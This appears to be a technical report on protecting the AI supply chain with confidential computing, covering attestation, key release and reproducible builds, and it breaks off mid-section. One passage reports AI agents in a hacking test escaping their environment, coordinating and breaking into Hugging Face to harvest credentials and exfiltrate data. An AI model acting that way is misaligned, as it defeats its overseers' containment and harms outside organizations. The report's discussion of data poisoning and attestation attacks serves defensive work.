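# Securing the AI supply chain with confidential computing, from data acquisition to model deployment

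## What is the AI supply chain, and what does confidential computing add?

The AI supply chain is the set of organizations, data, software and machines involved in producing an AI model, from collecting the raw data to delivering the model to its users. Few models are the work of a single organization. A company may start from a downloaded model, train it on rented computers with records somebody else collected, and then sell the result to a customer who saw none of these steps. Confidential computing runs programs in a protected part of a processor, where the machine's owner cannot read or change the data the program is using, and it lets outsiders check which program is running. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA build the features it needs into their server chips, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have them.

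Many organizations know little about the supply chain behind their own AI systems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a joint study by Plexal, a British technology company, and GCSCC, a cybersecurity center at Oxford University, surveyed 18 people from 13 organizations. Of these people, 78% said their organization had only limited or partial visibility into its AI supply chain. Because the sample was so small, the figure is at best an indication.

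### From records to a running model

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, maps the chain across four dimensions (data, model, application and infrastructure) and two stages. In "model generation", developers train, adapt and store a model. In "model integration and consumption", other organizations build it into their own systems. The paper's tables describe each threat, its mitigation and its impact, but don't estimate how often the threat occurs, so the map works better as a checklist than as a measure of risk.

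In a hypothetical example, a hospital group holds several million patient records, and a developer wants to use them to train a model that reads a patient's file and warns of dangerous drug combinations. The developer owns no large computers, so it rents them from a cloud operator. A clinic chain with no ties to the hospitals will run the finished model on its own patients' files. The hospital group is the data provider, and the clinic chain is the deployer. An artifact is any file that travels between the parties, such as a dataset, training code or a finished model. A handoff is a point where control of an artifact passes from one party to another.

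In the first stage, data acquisition, the hospital group gives the developer access to its records. The developer also downloads a general-purpose language model from a hub, a website where developers share models, because adapting an existing model costs far less than training a new one. That model was trained mostly on text that programs collected from the web. The Coalition points out that an attacker can post false material on public pages for such programs to collect. A dataset that consists of links can also change after somebody has checked it, because the linked pages can change.

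Staff or contractors then prepare the data by removing duplicates, correcting errors, filling in missing values and labeling examples. Each person and tool involved can alter the data, as can anyone with write access to the storage. A single compromised software package could change records without anyone noticing.

For training, the developer moves the data, code and downloaded model onto the cloud operator's machines. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Some of the most sensitive settings are only a few numbers. Developers commonly set the share of training examples that comes from each source, and the Coalition gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who can edit those three numbers can change what the model learns without editing any documents. Long training runs also save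 checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, so that training can resume after a failure. A malicious insider could alter the latest checkpoint and force a restart, and training would continue from the altered copy.

At evaluation, the developer or an outside auditor tests the model. The clinic chain receives a claim about the model, usually a score, and will probably never see the test itself. If nobody can repeat an evaluation, fraudulent results can get a bad model deployed.

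During distribution, the weights go to a hub or directly to a customer. The file format matters because files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run arbitrary code on the computer that opens them.

The clinic chain may deploy the model on its own servers or on rented ones, or it may pay a provider to run everything. If it pays a provider, it never holds the weights, and the provider can change the setup without notice. Once the model is in use, patient files also flow from the clinics to whoever operates it, and some may end up in the next round of training.

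### What the parties fear from one another

Data owners, the hosts of the computation, model owners and the people who receive the results are usually different parties with little reason to trust each other, as Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, observe in their survey of the field. In the example the fears look like this:

| Party | What it brings | What it fears |
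|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Patient records | The developer or the cloud operator copies the records, or uses them for something outside the agreement |
| Developer | Training code, finished weights | Somebody plants false entries in the records; the cloud operator or the clinic chain copies the weights |
| Cloud operator | Machines, storage, network | A customer's program attacks its systems; a customer blames it for a leak that happened elsewhere |
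| Clinic chain | Its own patients' files | The downloaded file is not the one the developer made; the developer's claims about data or test scores are false; the operator reads the patients' files |

Some of this has already happened elsewhere. Plexal and GCSCC list the 2023 leak of the weights of Meta's LLaMA model and a malicious 2022 package that imitated a component of the PyTorch machine-learning library and stole data from the computers of people who installed it.

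A hub that hosts models and datasets is an attractive target because one altered file reaches everyone who downloads it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into one such hub, Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters.

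Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Its later timeline, quoted by Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), limits the customer content that the agents accessed to five datasets with apparent links to the hacking test. The agents did write to the hub. They used datasets under their own control to carry out stolen output, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also held credentials with write access and had harvested others for code repositories. As Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the absence of an unauthorized package does not mean that nobody could have shipped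 one. The break-in is good evidence that an intruder can get deep inside a major hub, but it provides no evidence that poisoned models reached users.

### What ordinary tools protect

The four parties would normally start with a contract. The hospital group can forbid the developer to keep copies and set a penalty for doing so, but it has to discover a breach before it can enforce the contract. Access control limits who may open which files, but it does little against the people who administer the system, and on a rented machine some of them work for the cloud operator.

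Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures protect files against swapping. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash if the hashing method is modern and sound. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it has not changed since.

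If the developer signs the weights and the clinic chain checks the signature after downloading, the chain can detect a swap on the hub. This check would have helped Hugging Face's users in July 2026 because it does not depend on the hub's account of what the intruders did, as long as the developer keeps the secret key somewhere else. The Coalition recommends checking signatures after training, before deployment and again while the model runs. A signature does not show how the developer made the file, so even weights trained on records the developer had no right to use can carry a valid one.

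The hospital group can encrypt its records in storage and in transit to the cloud, so a thief who copies them can't read them without the key. But models generally need unencrypted data to operate, as the Coalition notes, so on an ordinary server the records and the model's weights are readable in memory during training. The operating system can read and alter that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers. Anyone who controls either one, including the cloud operator, therefore has the same access for as long as training lasts.

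### What protected hardware adds

Confidential computing closes this gap by protecting data in use, meaning data that a program is working on at that moment. This protection is added to encryption in storage and in transit. Under the definition of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, the program must run in a "hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment". *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025), a talk by the Consortium's executive director, emphasizes the words "hardware-based" and "attested" in that definition.

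A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator, operating system and hypervisor cannot read its memory. Usually, the data stay encrypted in the memory chips and are decrypted only inside the processor. A TEE can hold one small program or a whole virtual machine, the software imitation of a computer that cloud customers normally rent. A virtual machine that runs as a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The two main technologies for CVMs are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. CVMs suit AI work because developers can move existing training software into them with few changes. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models.

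Isolation alone would not reassure the hospital group, because it cannot see whether the cloud operator is using a TEE. Bursell illustrates the problem by asking an audience member, whom he does not trust, to run a program in a TEE. The man says he has done so, but Bursell cannot rely on the answer because it comes from the person he distrusts. Measurement and attestation address this. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software or data in the TEE, so any change to them changes the hash. An attestation is a statement of what the TEE is running. The hardware signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, and another party can check it remotely.

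With these tools, the hospital group can send its records in encrypted form and keep the key until an attestation shows that a genuine TEE is running the training program both sides agreed on. The cloud operator supplies the hardware but sees only encrypted data. Later, the clinic chain can require a similar attestation before it sends a patient's file to a model on someone else's machine.

Bursell also wants to link these checks. He lists six places where someone could interfere: the datasets, the model in training, the model during deployment, the model in use, the user's question, and the answer. In his scheme, the training environment issues a signed certificate, the running model carries that certificate, and a user can trace an answer back to the original data. He presented this as a sketch, with a single TEE at each step. Asked about models that spread over many processors, he said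 the standards and software for that were still in progress.

The parties must still trust the chip maker and rely on its design having no flaws, and someone with physical access to the machine may still be able to attack it. A TEE also doesn't fix bugs in the program it protects. If Hugging Face had run its upload software in TEEs, the malicious dataset could still have exploited the same two flaws.

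Cryptographic methods can also protect a computation from the machine's owner, without a special chip. Homomorphic encryption lets the cloud operator compute on encrypted records and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In secure multi-party computation, several parties, such as hospital groups, jointly compute a result without showing each other their inputs. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a stated computation ran correctly while hiding its secret inputs, but whoever produces the proof must hold those inputs in readable form, so it would not keep the hospital group's records from the developer. These methods are slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites about five minutes per token (a word or part of one) for a model of 7 billion parameters under multi-party computation, and about a minute to prove the work of a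 network with only 18 million parameters. For a model of 8 billion parameters on NVIDIA's protected hardware, the slowdown is under 7%. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues caution that the methods are hard to compare because each requires trust in something different: a TEE in the manufacturer and the absence of side-channel leaks, multi-party computation in the parties not colluding, and a zero-knowledge proof only in the difficulty of certain mathematical problems. They nevertheless consider TEEs the only practical choice at present for heavy computation on private data.

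### Secrecy, process and quality

Secrecy, integrity of process and quality of result are separate claims, but the phrase "the model comes from a secure environment" mixes them up. Secrecy means that no unauthorized party read the records or the weights. Integrity of process means that the stated program ran on the stated inputs. Quality of result means that the model is accurate and safe enough for its purpose, which a secure environment does not by itself establish.

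Allen and colleagues write integrity of process as an equation:

Output = Program(Input)

For the clinic chain, Output is the set of weights, Program is the training code, and Input is the hospital group's data. A certificate that the equation holds rules out a swapped dataset or a tampered run. It does not establish whether Program was a sensible way to train a model or whether Input was true. The paper's example is a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

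Secrecy and integrity can fail separately. Mo and colleagues describe an "honest-but-curious" host, which runs every computation correctly but also reads the data, breaking secrecy while leaving integrity intact. A developer who trains on public data may have no secrets to keep but still need to prove which data they used. But secrecy often depends on integrity. Suppose the clinic chain sends a patient's file over an encrypted channel to a TEE, and the program inside forwards every file to an insurance company. The insurer gets the file even though the encryption and the hardware both worked. The clinic chain therefore needs to know which program is running before it can rely on the TEE's isolation.

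Even if a TEE hides the model's weights perfectly, attackers can also exploit the answers it delivers. In a membership inference attack, someone uses the model to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. In a model stealing attack, someone collects many questions and answers and trains an imitation on them.

Judging a model's quality requires evidence beyond attestation. An auditor can run a test inside a TEE to prove that a specific model achieved a given score on a given test set, which would stop a developer from inventing the score. But deciding whether the test patients resemble the clinic chain's patients requires medical and statistical knowledge. Attestation also doesn't detect errors in the training data. Suppose one hospital in the group entered penicillin allergies in the wrong field for three years. Even if training ran in a genuine TEE, with the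 agreed program and exactly the agreed records, and the attestation was correct, the clinic chain would receive a model that had learned to overlook penicillin allergies.

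## How does a machine prove what it is running?

Remote attestation gives the hospital group evidence of what is running that the cloud operator cannot forge. While a confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it. The hospital group then sends a new random number, and the hardware signs the hashes together with that number, using a key that the chip's maker has certified. The hospital group checks the signature and compares the hashes with its reference values, the hashes it expects from the agreed software.

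All of this depends on a root of trust, a component the checker has to accept without evidence because no lower-level component can measure it. In a server processor, the root of trust consists of secrets the manufacturer built into the chip, along with the circuits and firmware that use them.

### Measuring software as it starts

A CVM starts from many pieces of memory, and its measurement has to cover all of them. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor loads the starting memory one page (a small, fixed-size block) at a time. For each page, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a security processor on the chip computes:

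new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

A digest is the output of SHA-384, a standard hashing method. Each digest depends on the one before it, so the final value changes if anyone alters a single byte, loads a page at a different address or loads the pages in a different order. Anyone who has the same files and settings can compute the final value in advance. To keep it predictable, the security processor records only the address, not the contents, of the page where it will later write random keys for the CVM.

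In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line, the initial ramdisk (a small file system that Linux uses while starting) and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover disks the CVM opens later or code the CVM downloads. If the developer's training program is on such a disk, changing the program does not change the launch measurement.

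Intel's TDX provides registers for this later software. One register, the MRTD, holds the launch measurement. Four others, the runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), start at zero, and software inside the CVM can add to them. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) gives the rule, in which || means joining two values end to end:

RTMR[i] = SHA-384(RTMR[i] || value)

Software can extend a register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. To reach a given final value, it would have to add the same values in the same order. A program whose hash is already in the register therefore cannot erase the record that it was started.

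The firmware has to hash the kernel before starting it, and the kernel has to hash the training program before starting that, because a malicious program that ran first could record a false hash. If one layer doesn't hash the next, the final evidence contains nothing about the software above that layer. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes this layer-by-layer process as layered attestation. It sets out the remote attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

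### Intel TDX: from report to signed quote

Suppose the hospital group's random number has reached a CVM on an Intel processor. The program in the CVM passes the number to the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot access. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the module calls an instruction that no other software may use. The processor then produces a report containing the program's data, the measurement registers and the security version numbers of the TDX components on that machine.

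The processor also attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from the report and a secret key. Anyone who changes the report without the key cannot produce a matching MAC. But checking the MAC requires the same key, which stays inside the processor, so the hospital group cannot check the report, which is useful only on the machine that made it.

A program called the quoting enclave converts the report into a form outsiders can check. It runs on the same machine in its own small TEE, built with SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs. The hypervisor passes the report to the quoting enclave and could tamper with it, but *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MAC would expose any change. The quoting enclave has the processor check the MAC, then signs the report with a private attestation key. Intel calls the signed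 report a quote.

To trust the quote, the hospital group needs to know that the attestation key is genuine. *SoK* (2025), a study of CVMs in public clouds, describes how certificates establish this. Another Intel enclave on the machine signs the public half of the attestation key with a provisioning certification key, and Intel issues a certificate for that second key. The hospital group can follow these signatures from the quote up to Intel's root certificate. Intel issues the machine's certificate only after the operator registers it. Intel's *TDX Enabling Guide* requires registration at first boot and again whenever the operator adds or swaps a processor.

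A valid signature shows that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote. The hospital group must still check that the measurements match its reference values, that the quote contains its random number and that the TDX components are recent enough. When Intel fixes a flaw, an updated machine gets a new attestation key that reflects the fix, so a checker can tell whether the operator installed the update. The lists of current versions and revoked certificates expire 30 days after download, and a checker using an old copy can miss a recent revocation.

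### AMD SEV-SNP: a signing key that changes with the firmware

AMD's security processor measures the CVM and also builds and signs the report, so AMD's design needs no quoting enclave to convert the evidence before it leaves the machine. The CVM requests the report over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read or alter.

The signing key is AMD's most distinctive choice. AMD calls it the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), and the chip derives it from two inputs:

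VCEK = f(secret fixed in the chip, firmware versions)

The function f is one-way, so nobody can compute the secret from the key. Two chips with the same firmware have different keys, and a chip's key changes with each firmware update. If an attacker exploits a flaw in old firmware to steal its key, they cannot use it to compute the new key the chip signs with after the update. The stolen key still produces valid signatures for the old version, so the hospital group also has to set a minimum version and refuse anything older. The design fails if someone extracts the chip's secret, which researchers have done on one early generation of chips.

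AMD certifies each VCEK with an intermediate key, which it certifies with its root key. Asad and colleagues advise checkers to keep their own copy of the root certificate, because a network attacker could replace a downloaded copy with a fake. Some cloud companies would rather not reveal a VCEK, since it identifies one physical chip. AMD offers them an alternative key that certifies the same facts without identifying the chip.

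SEV-SNP can also block the wrong software from starting. The software's owner can sign the expected measurement in advance. At the end of the launch, the security processor compares it with the actual measurement and does not let the CVM start if they differ. Without this check, a hypervisor could launch a modified image, and the hospital group would notice only when it checked the report, after the image had already run.

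| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| What signs the evidence | Quoting enclave, after checking the processor's MAC | Security processor on the same chip |
| Where later software leaves a trace | Four runtime registers in the quote | Outside the launch measurement, for example in a virtual security chip |
| Effect of a firmware fix on the key | Machine gets a new attestation key | Chip derives a different VCEK |
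| Free field | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |

### The free field

Both kinds of report contain a 64-byte field that the program in the CVM can fill with any data. The program puts the hospital group's random number in this field, and the hardware signs the field along with the rest of the report. This number is called a nonce, and the checker uses it only once. An attacker who recorded last week's valid report can't pass it off as new, because it contains a different nonce.

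The field can also hold a public key or its hash. Without that, the cloud operator could forward the hospital group's nonce to a genuine CVM, return the genuine report, and then set up the encrypted connection with its own computer. The attestation would be valid, but the hospital group would be sending its records to the operator's computer. To prevent this, the CVM creates a key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the field. The hospital group encrypts only to that key, so the operator can't read the records without the private key, which it doesn't have.

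A program can get around the field's size limit by writing a document of any length, such as a list of the datasets it has read, and placing the document's hash in the field. The checker receives the document separately and recomputes the hash to check that it matches. Later parts of the supply chain use this method to tie a model to its data and code.

The hardware signs whatever bytes the program supplies, so their meaning depends on the program. A measured program that reads a dataset and supplies its hash gives good evidence of what it read. But if an attacker takes over the program before it requests a report, they can supply their own public key and the hardware will sign it.

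### Who checks the evidence

The hospital group could verify every quote itself, but it would have to understand each chip maker's formats and certificates. *RFC 9334* separates the work into roles that different organizations can take on.

| Role | Task | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The CVM that will train the model |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A verification service, or software that the hospital group runs |
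| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The hospital group |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | Intel or AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever builds the agreed training software |

The attester's hardware signs the evidence, and the verifier signs the result. A relying party that accepts results needs to trust only the verifier's key and read only one format, but a careless or dishonest verifier can mislead it. The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. For instance, a verifier might accept any machine with current firmware, while the hospital group accepts only machines in its own country.

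Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for evidence to reach a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any relying party that asks. Similarly, a border officer relies on the authority that issued a passport and does not examine the traveler's birth certificate. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the answer, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers.

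The passport model suits a service with many users because one check serves them all. However, the result can become outdated, since the machine's state may change after the verifier issues it. A background check can use a fresh nonce every time, but the relying party needs a working verifier each time. The relying party may also see details of the machine's firmware that would help an attacker.

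*Remote Attestation*, from the language model developer Cohere, documents a commercial service that uses both models. Customers run a small program that encrypts their requests. If the language model runs on AMD hardware, this program sends a nonce and verifies the AMD evidence on the customer's own machine. If it runs on Intel hardware, Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the evidence and issues a signed token that expires after a few minutes. In that case the customer relies on Intel as both chipmaker and verifier, although Intel offers proof that its verification service runs unmodified code.

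A nonce shows only that the hardware signed the evidence after the checker chose the nonce. The measurements may be weeks old if the CVM started weeks ago. Signed timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but many TEEs have no trusted clock.

Running a verifier is harder than the role table suggests. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that each platform has its own evidence format and that cloud companies add wrappers. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats TDX and SEV-SNP on ordinary servers and on Microsoft's Azure cloud as four separate platforms. Each needs code that reads data an attacker may have written, and a bug in any of this code can compromise the verifier for all platforms. In TrustMee, the evidence arrives with its own checking program, which the verifier runs in a sandbox. The verifier includes the program's hash in the result, so the relying party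 can see which code produced it. This design limits the damage a bad checking program can do, but someone still has to decide which programs to trust.

### Adding the graphics processor

The evidence described so far covers the main processor but not the graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode cannot form a complete TEE by itself. It needs a main processor with a TEE to anchor the attestation, according to *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing groups of CVMs.

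The GPU produces its own signed report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the process on NVIDIA's H100, since much of the design is secret. NVIDIA fixes a unique identity key in each chip at the factory. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its fixed secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root.

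A program in the CVM sends the GPU a nonce and receives a report with 64 measurement records, covering components such as firmware and configuration. The program checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions in use. If the records match those values, the CVM can start using the GPU.

The CVM and the GPU also need a private channel, because data passing between them crosses hardware that the operator controls. As the GPU starts, the driver in the CVM and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100. The CVM encrypts its data and puts it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into its protected memory.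 Counters that advance with each transfer stop the operator from replaying old transfers.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GPU's controller but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable. An operator could read the metadata to see which stage a command had reached, and could change it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They could not assess the path that carries most computing work, because its software is closed-source. They also tested only a single GPU, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between several GPUs.

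Valid reports from a CVM and a GPU don't prove that the CVM is using that GPU. The operator could run the training CVM on a machine whose GPU is in ordinary mode, then send the hospital group that machine's quote with a report from another GPU in confidential mode. Both signatures would be valid. This substitution is possible because NVIDIA's reports do not identify the CVM that a GPU serves. According to the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), researchers exploited this gap by using a valid report from a GPU of their own.

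The CVM can use the free field to bind the two proofs. It obtains the GPU's report and puts a hash of it in the field before requesting its own quote, so the main processor's signature covers both. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this in their prototype with TDX and an H100. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a common format for such combined results on Azure and treats the binding as a condition for releasing secrets.

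The hash proves only that the software in the CVM chose that GPU report. For the binding to hold, the software must also take the report from the GPU with which it shares its encryption keys, and the checker can confirm this only if it knows what the measured software does. The binding also fails if an attacker has stolen the main processor's signing key and can forge the quote.

### Releasing a key

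Attestation becomes an actual barrier when a decryption key depends on it. The hospital group encrypts its records and gives the key to a key broker, a program that releases keys under a set policy. The policy lists the acceptable measurements and the oldest acceptable firmware versions. The cloud operator stores the encrypted records in the meantime. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The CVM asks for the key, and the broker replies with a fresh nonce. This stops an attacker from replaying an old attestation.
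2. The CVM creates a temporary key pair in its protected memory and checks its GPU. It puts a hash of the nonce, its public key and the GPU's report in the free field. The operator can no longer substitute its own public key or borrow a report from another GPU.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the free field. Ordinary software that imitates a CVM cannot produce this signature.
4. The broker checks the certificates, the revocation lists and the firmware versions. This excludes invented chips and machines that lack a required security fix.
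5. The broker recomputes the hash in the free field, compares the measurements with the policy and confirms that debugging is off. A CVM with altered software gets no key, provided that the measurements cover the altered part. Nor does a CVM in debug mode, which could expose its memory.
6. The broker encrypts the records' key with the CVM's public key and sends it. Anyone who intercepts the message, including the operator, cannot open it.
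7. The CVM decrypts first the key and then the records, all inside protected memory. An operator that copies the contents of the memory chips gets only encrypted data.

The same exchange can protect a model's weights, with the developer in the hospital group's place.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to computers that Manifold Labs rents out and anonymous providers own. For each computer, the company prepares an encrypted disk, calculates the measurement that the CVM should have and stores that value with the disk's key in a broker. Early in the startup, a small program in the initial ramdisk requests a quote, and the broker has Intel Trust Authority verify it. If a provider has changed the kernel or the firmware, the measurement doesn't match the stored value, so the broker withholds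 the key and the disk stays encrypted.

After the first success, Manifold's broker accepts requests for that CVM only from the same internet address. Patidar and colleagues intend this to make it harder to copy the disk to another machine. An internet address is weak identification, because two machines behind one router can share it.

Whoever controls the broker can give the key to anyone. The hospital group can run the broker itself or demand an attestation from the broker before giving it the key. The second option requires a broker that runs in a TEE, like the one in Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*.

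### What a valid attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the agreed image contains a backdoor, the hardware will still measure it and sign the result, and the hash will match the reference value. Trust in the reference value therefore depends on how well the source code was reviewed, and the checker also needs a way to confirm that the reviewed code produced the measured program.

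Attestation does not make the program's inputs true either: a file with misfiled penicillin allergies has an equally valid hash.

The remaining gap is that a CVM's behavior can change after launch without changing its launch measurement. An attacker can cause this by exploiting a flaw in the running kernel, and so can someone with legitimate access. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage programs across groups of machines. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a CVM that has already passed attestation and read the data there with full privileges.

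Confidential AI encountered a related problem because its CVMs start before they receive their containers, the packaged programs that do the work. Two CVMs with the same starting image therefore produce the same launch measurement, even if only one runs the agreed program. A broker that checked only that measurement would give the key to both.

Manifold's CVMs attest again about every 72 minutes, which shows that each CVM still runs on genuine hardware in confidential mode. But the launch measurement is the same each time, so a new quote will reveal a program that started since the last one only if something in the CVM measured the program and added the result to the evidence.

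Schambach and colleagues add a component to the CVM's kernel that hashes each AI program as it runs and sends the signed hash to a separate service. The service releases keys to the program, not to the whole CVM, and the kernel blocks attempts to copy the program's memory, so an administrator who opens a command line does not get the keys. The launch measurement covers the added component, so the chain of measurements runs unbroken from the hardware to the program.

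A correct hash of a program does not show that an attacker has not tampered with its execution. Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its instructions, so a checker can detect jumps that the code should never make. *WarpGuard* (2026) extends this to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together, by tracing the work on the GPU and linking each piece to the instruction that launched it. The prototype detects attacks that redirect a running GPU program, but it slows programs moderately. It works entirely in software and is meant for security-critical embedded devices, which are far smaller than the machines that train large models.

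## Who vouches for the code inside the protected machine?

A measurement that matches its reference value does not show that the software keeps the patient records private. If the developer supplied the reference value, a match shows only that the machine is running the developer's program. According to *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, reference values often come from a third party, and users have no way to audit them.

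Someone therefore has to show that the number belongs to code that neither leaks the records nor copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, divides this task in two. Source assurance means that the parties can read the program's source code, the text programmers write, and check what it does. Binary assurance means that the binary, the version the machine runs, matches that source. The white paper covers programs that run finished models, but training programs raise the same two problems.

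### Why one party's build is not enough

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements for source assurance. The model owner and the cloud operator can own the source jointly, which lets both of them audit it but leaves out whoever supplies the data. Or they can publish it, so that the hospital group can audit it too. The developer gives up little by publishing if the program is a generic loader that receives the weights in encrypted form and contains no secrets of its own.

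Binary assurance is harder because somebody has to compile the source, add ready-made libraries and pack everything into an image that a CVM can start. If the developer does this, the hospital group can't rule out added code that sends the records elsewhere. If the hospital group does it, the developer has the same worry about the weights, and a build by the cloud operator would satisfy neither.

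Attackers can tamper with a build even when the builder is honest. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, attackers on the company's build server swapped a source file during the build (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, *Attestable Builds*, 2025). The source repository was unchanged, and only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the swap. Attackers can also target the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about SGX programs whose build process downloaded tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

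### Building the program twice

A reproducible build gives the same output, byte for byte, whenever someone repeats it with the same source, tools and settings. The developer publishes the image, and the hospital group builds its own copy from the audited source and compares the hashes. The group has then calculated the reference value itself and no longer needs to trust the developer's build.

Ordinary build tools don't produce identical output from the same source code every time. Compilers write the date and the folder's path into their output, and archive programs store files in whatever order the disk returns them. Digital signatures made during a build usually depend on random numbers, so they differ every time. The program's dependencies (the outside software it needs) must also be reproducible, or the image's hash will differ.

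Few builds repeat exactly when nobody has prepared the software for it. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build Docker container images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that included build instructions. Only 56% yielded an image, and 2.7% of those were reproducible as found. After Solarin adjusted the build infrastructure, 78.7% still weren't reproducible, largely because of developers' choices, such as leaving caches and logs in the image or not specifying exact dependency versions.

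*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tested two automatic rebuilding tools on 10,449 releases of popular packages for Python, the usual language for AI software. The tools rebuilt 68.0% and 56.5% of the releases, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of those rebuilds were identical to the published packages. The study left out packages with compiled parts, such as code for NVIDIA's GPUs, which are even harder to reproduce. With a comparison tool that ignores harmless differences, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used the same source matched. The hospital group could also rely on this weaker match by computing its reference value from the published file after the comparison tool accepts it, but it would then have to trust that tool.

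Projects that work at reproducibility do much better. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports reproducibility rates between 69% and 91% from 2017 to 2023 for Nix, a package manager that fixes all the inputs to a build. The Linux distribution Debian has cut its share of unreproducible packages to 2.0%, although Hugenroth and colleagues note that the project took twelve years to produce a fully reproducible image.

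*Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta built the Linux kernel twice, hashed each of about 4,800 compiled files and compared the two lists. They traced each mismatch to a cause, which they fixed or disabled before building again. For example, they disabled module signing, a security feature that creates a new key for every build. In the end, both kernels had the same hash. So far, the team has done this only with the public version of the kernel, not the modified one that WhatsApp uses in production.

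Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in CVMs for its customers, says its whole CVM image is byte-for-byte reproducible. It also publishes the expected measurements in a transparency log, a public, append-only list of signed records in which anyone can detect later changes. If Tinfoil made a special image for one customer, its measurement would either be missing from the log or be publicly visible there. But a reproducible image protects customers only if someone independent rebuilds it for every release.

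### Building inside a TEE

Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for software that would take too much work to make reproducible. The build runs in a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs. A checker verifies this statement instead of repeating the build, so the output doesn't have to be identical each time.

Moving an ordinary build server into a TEE would not be enough. A build runs scripts that come with the project and its dependencies, and a malicious script could take over the machine and falsify the record without changing the launch measurement. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore put a sandbox inside the TEE. The build runs in the sandbox, while a small program outside it, the Enclave Client, keeps the record:

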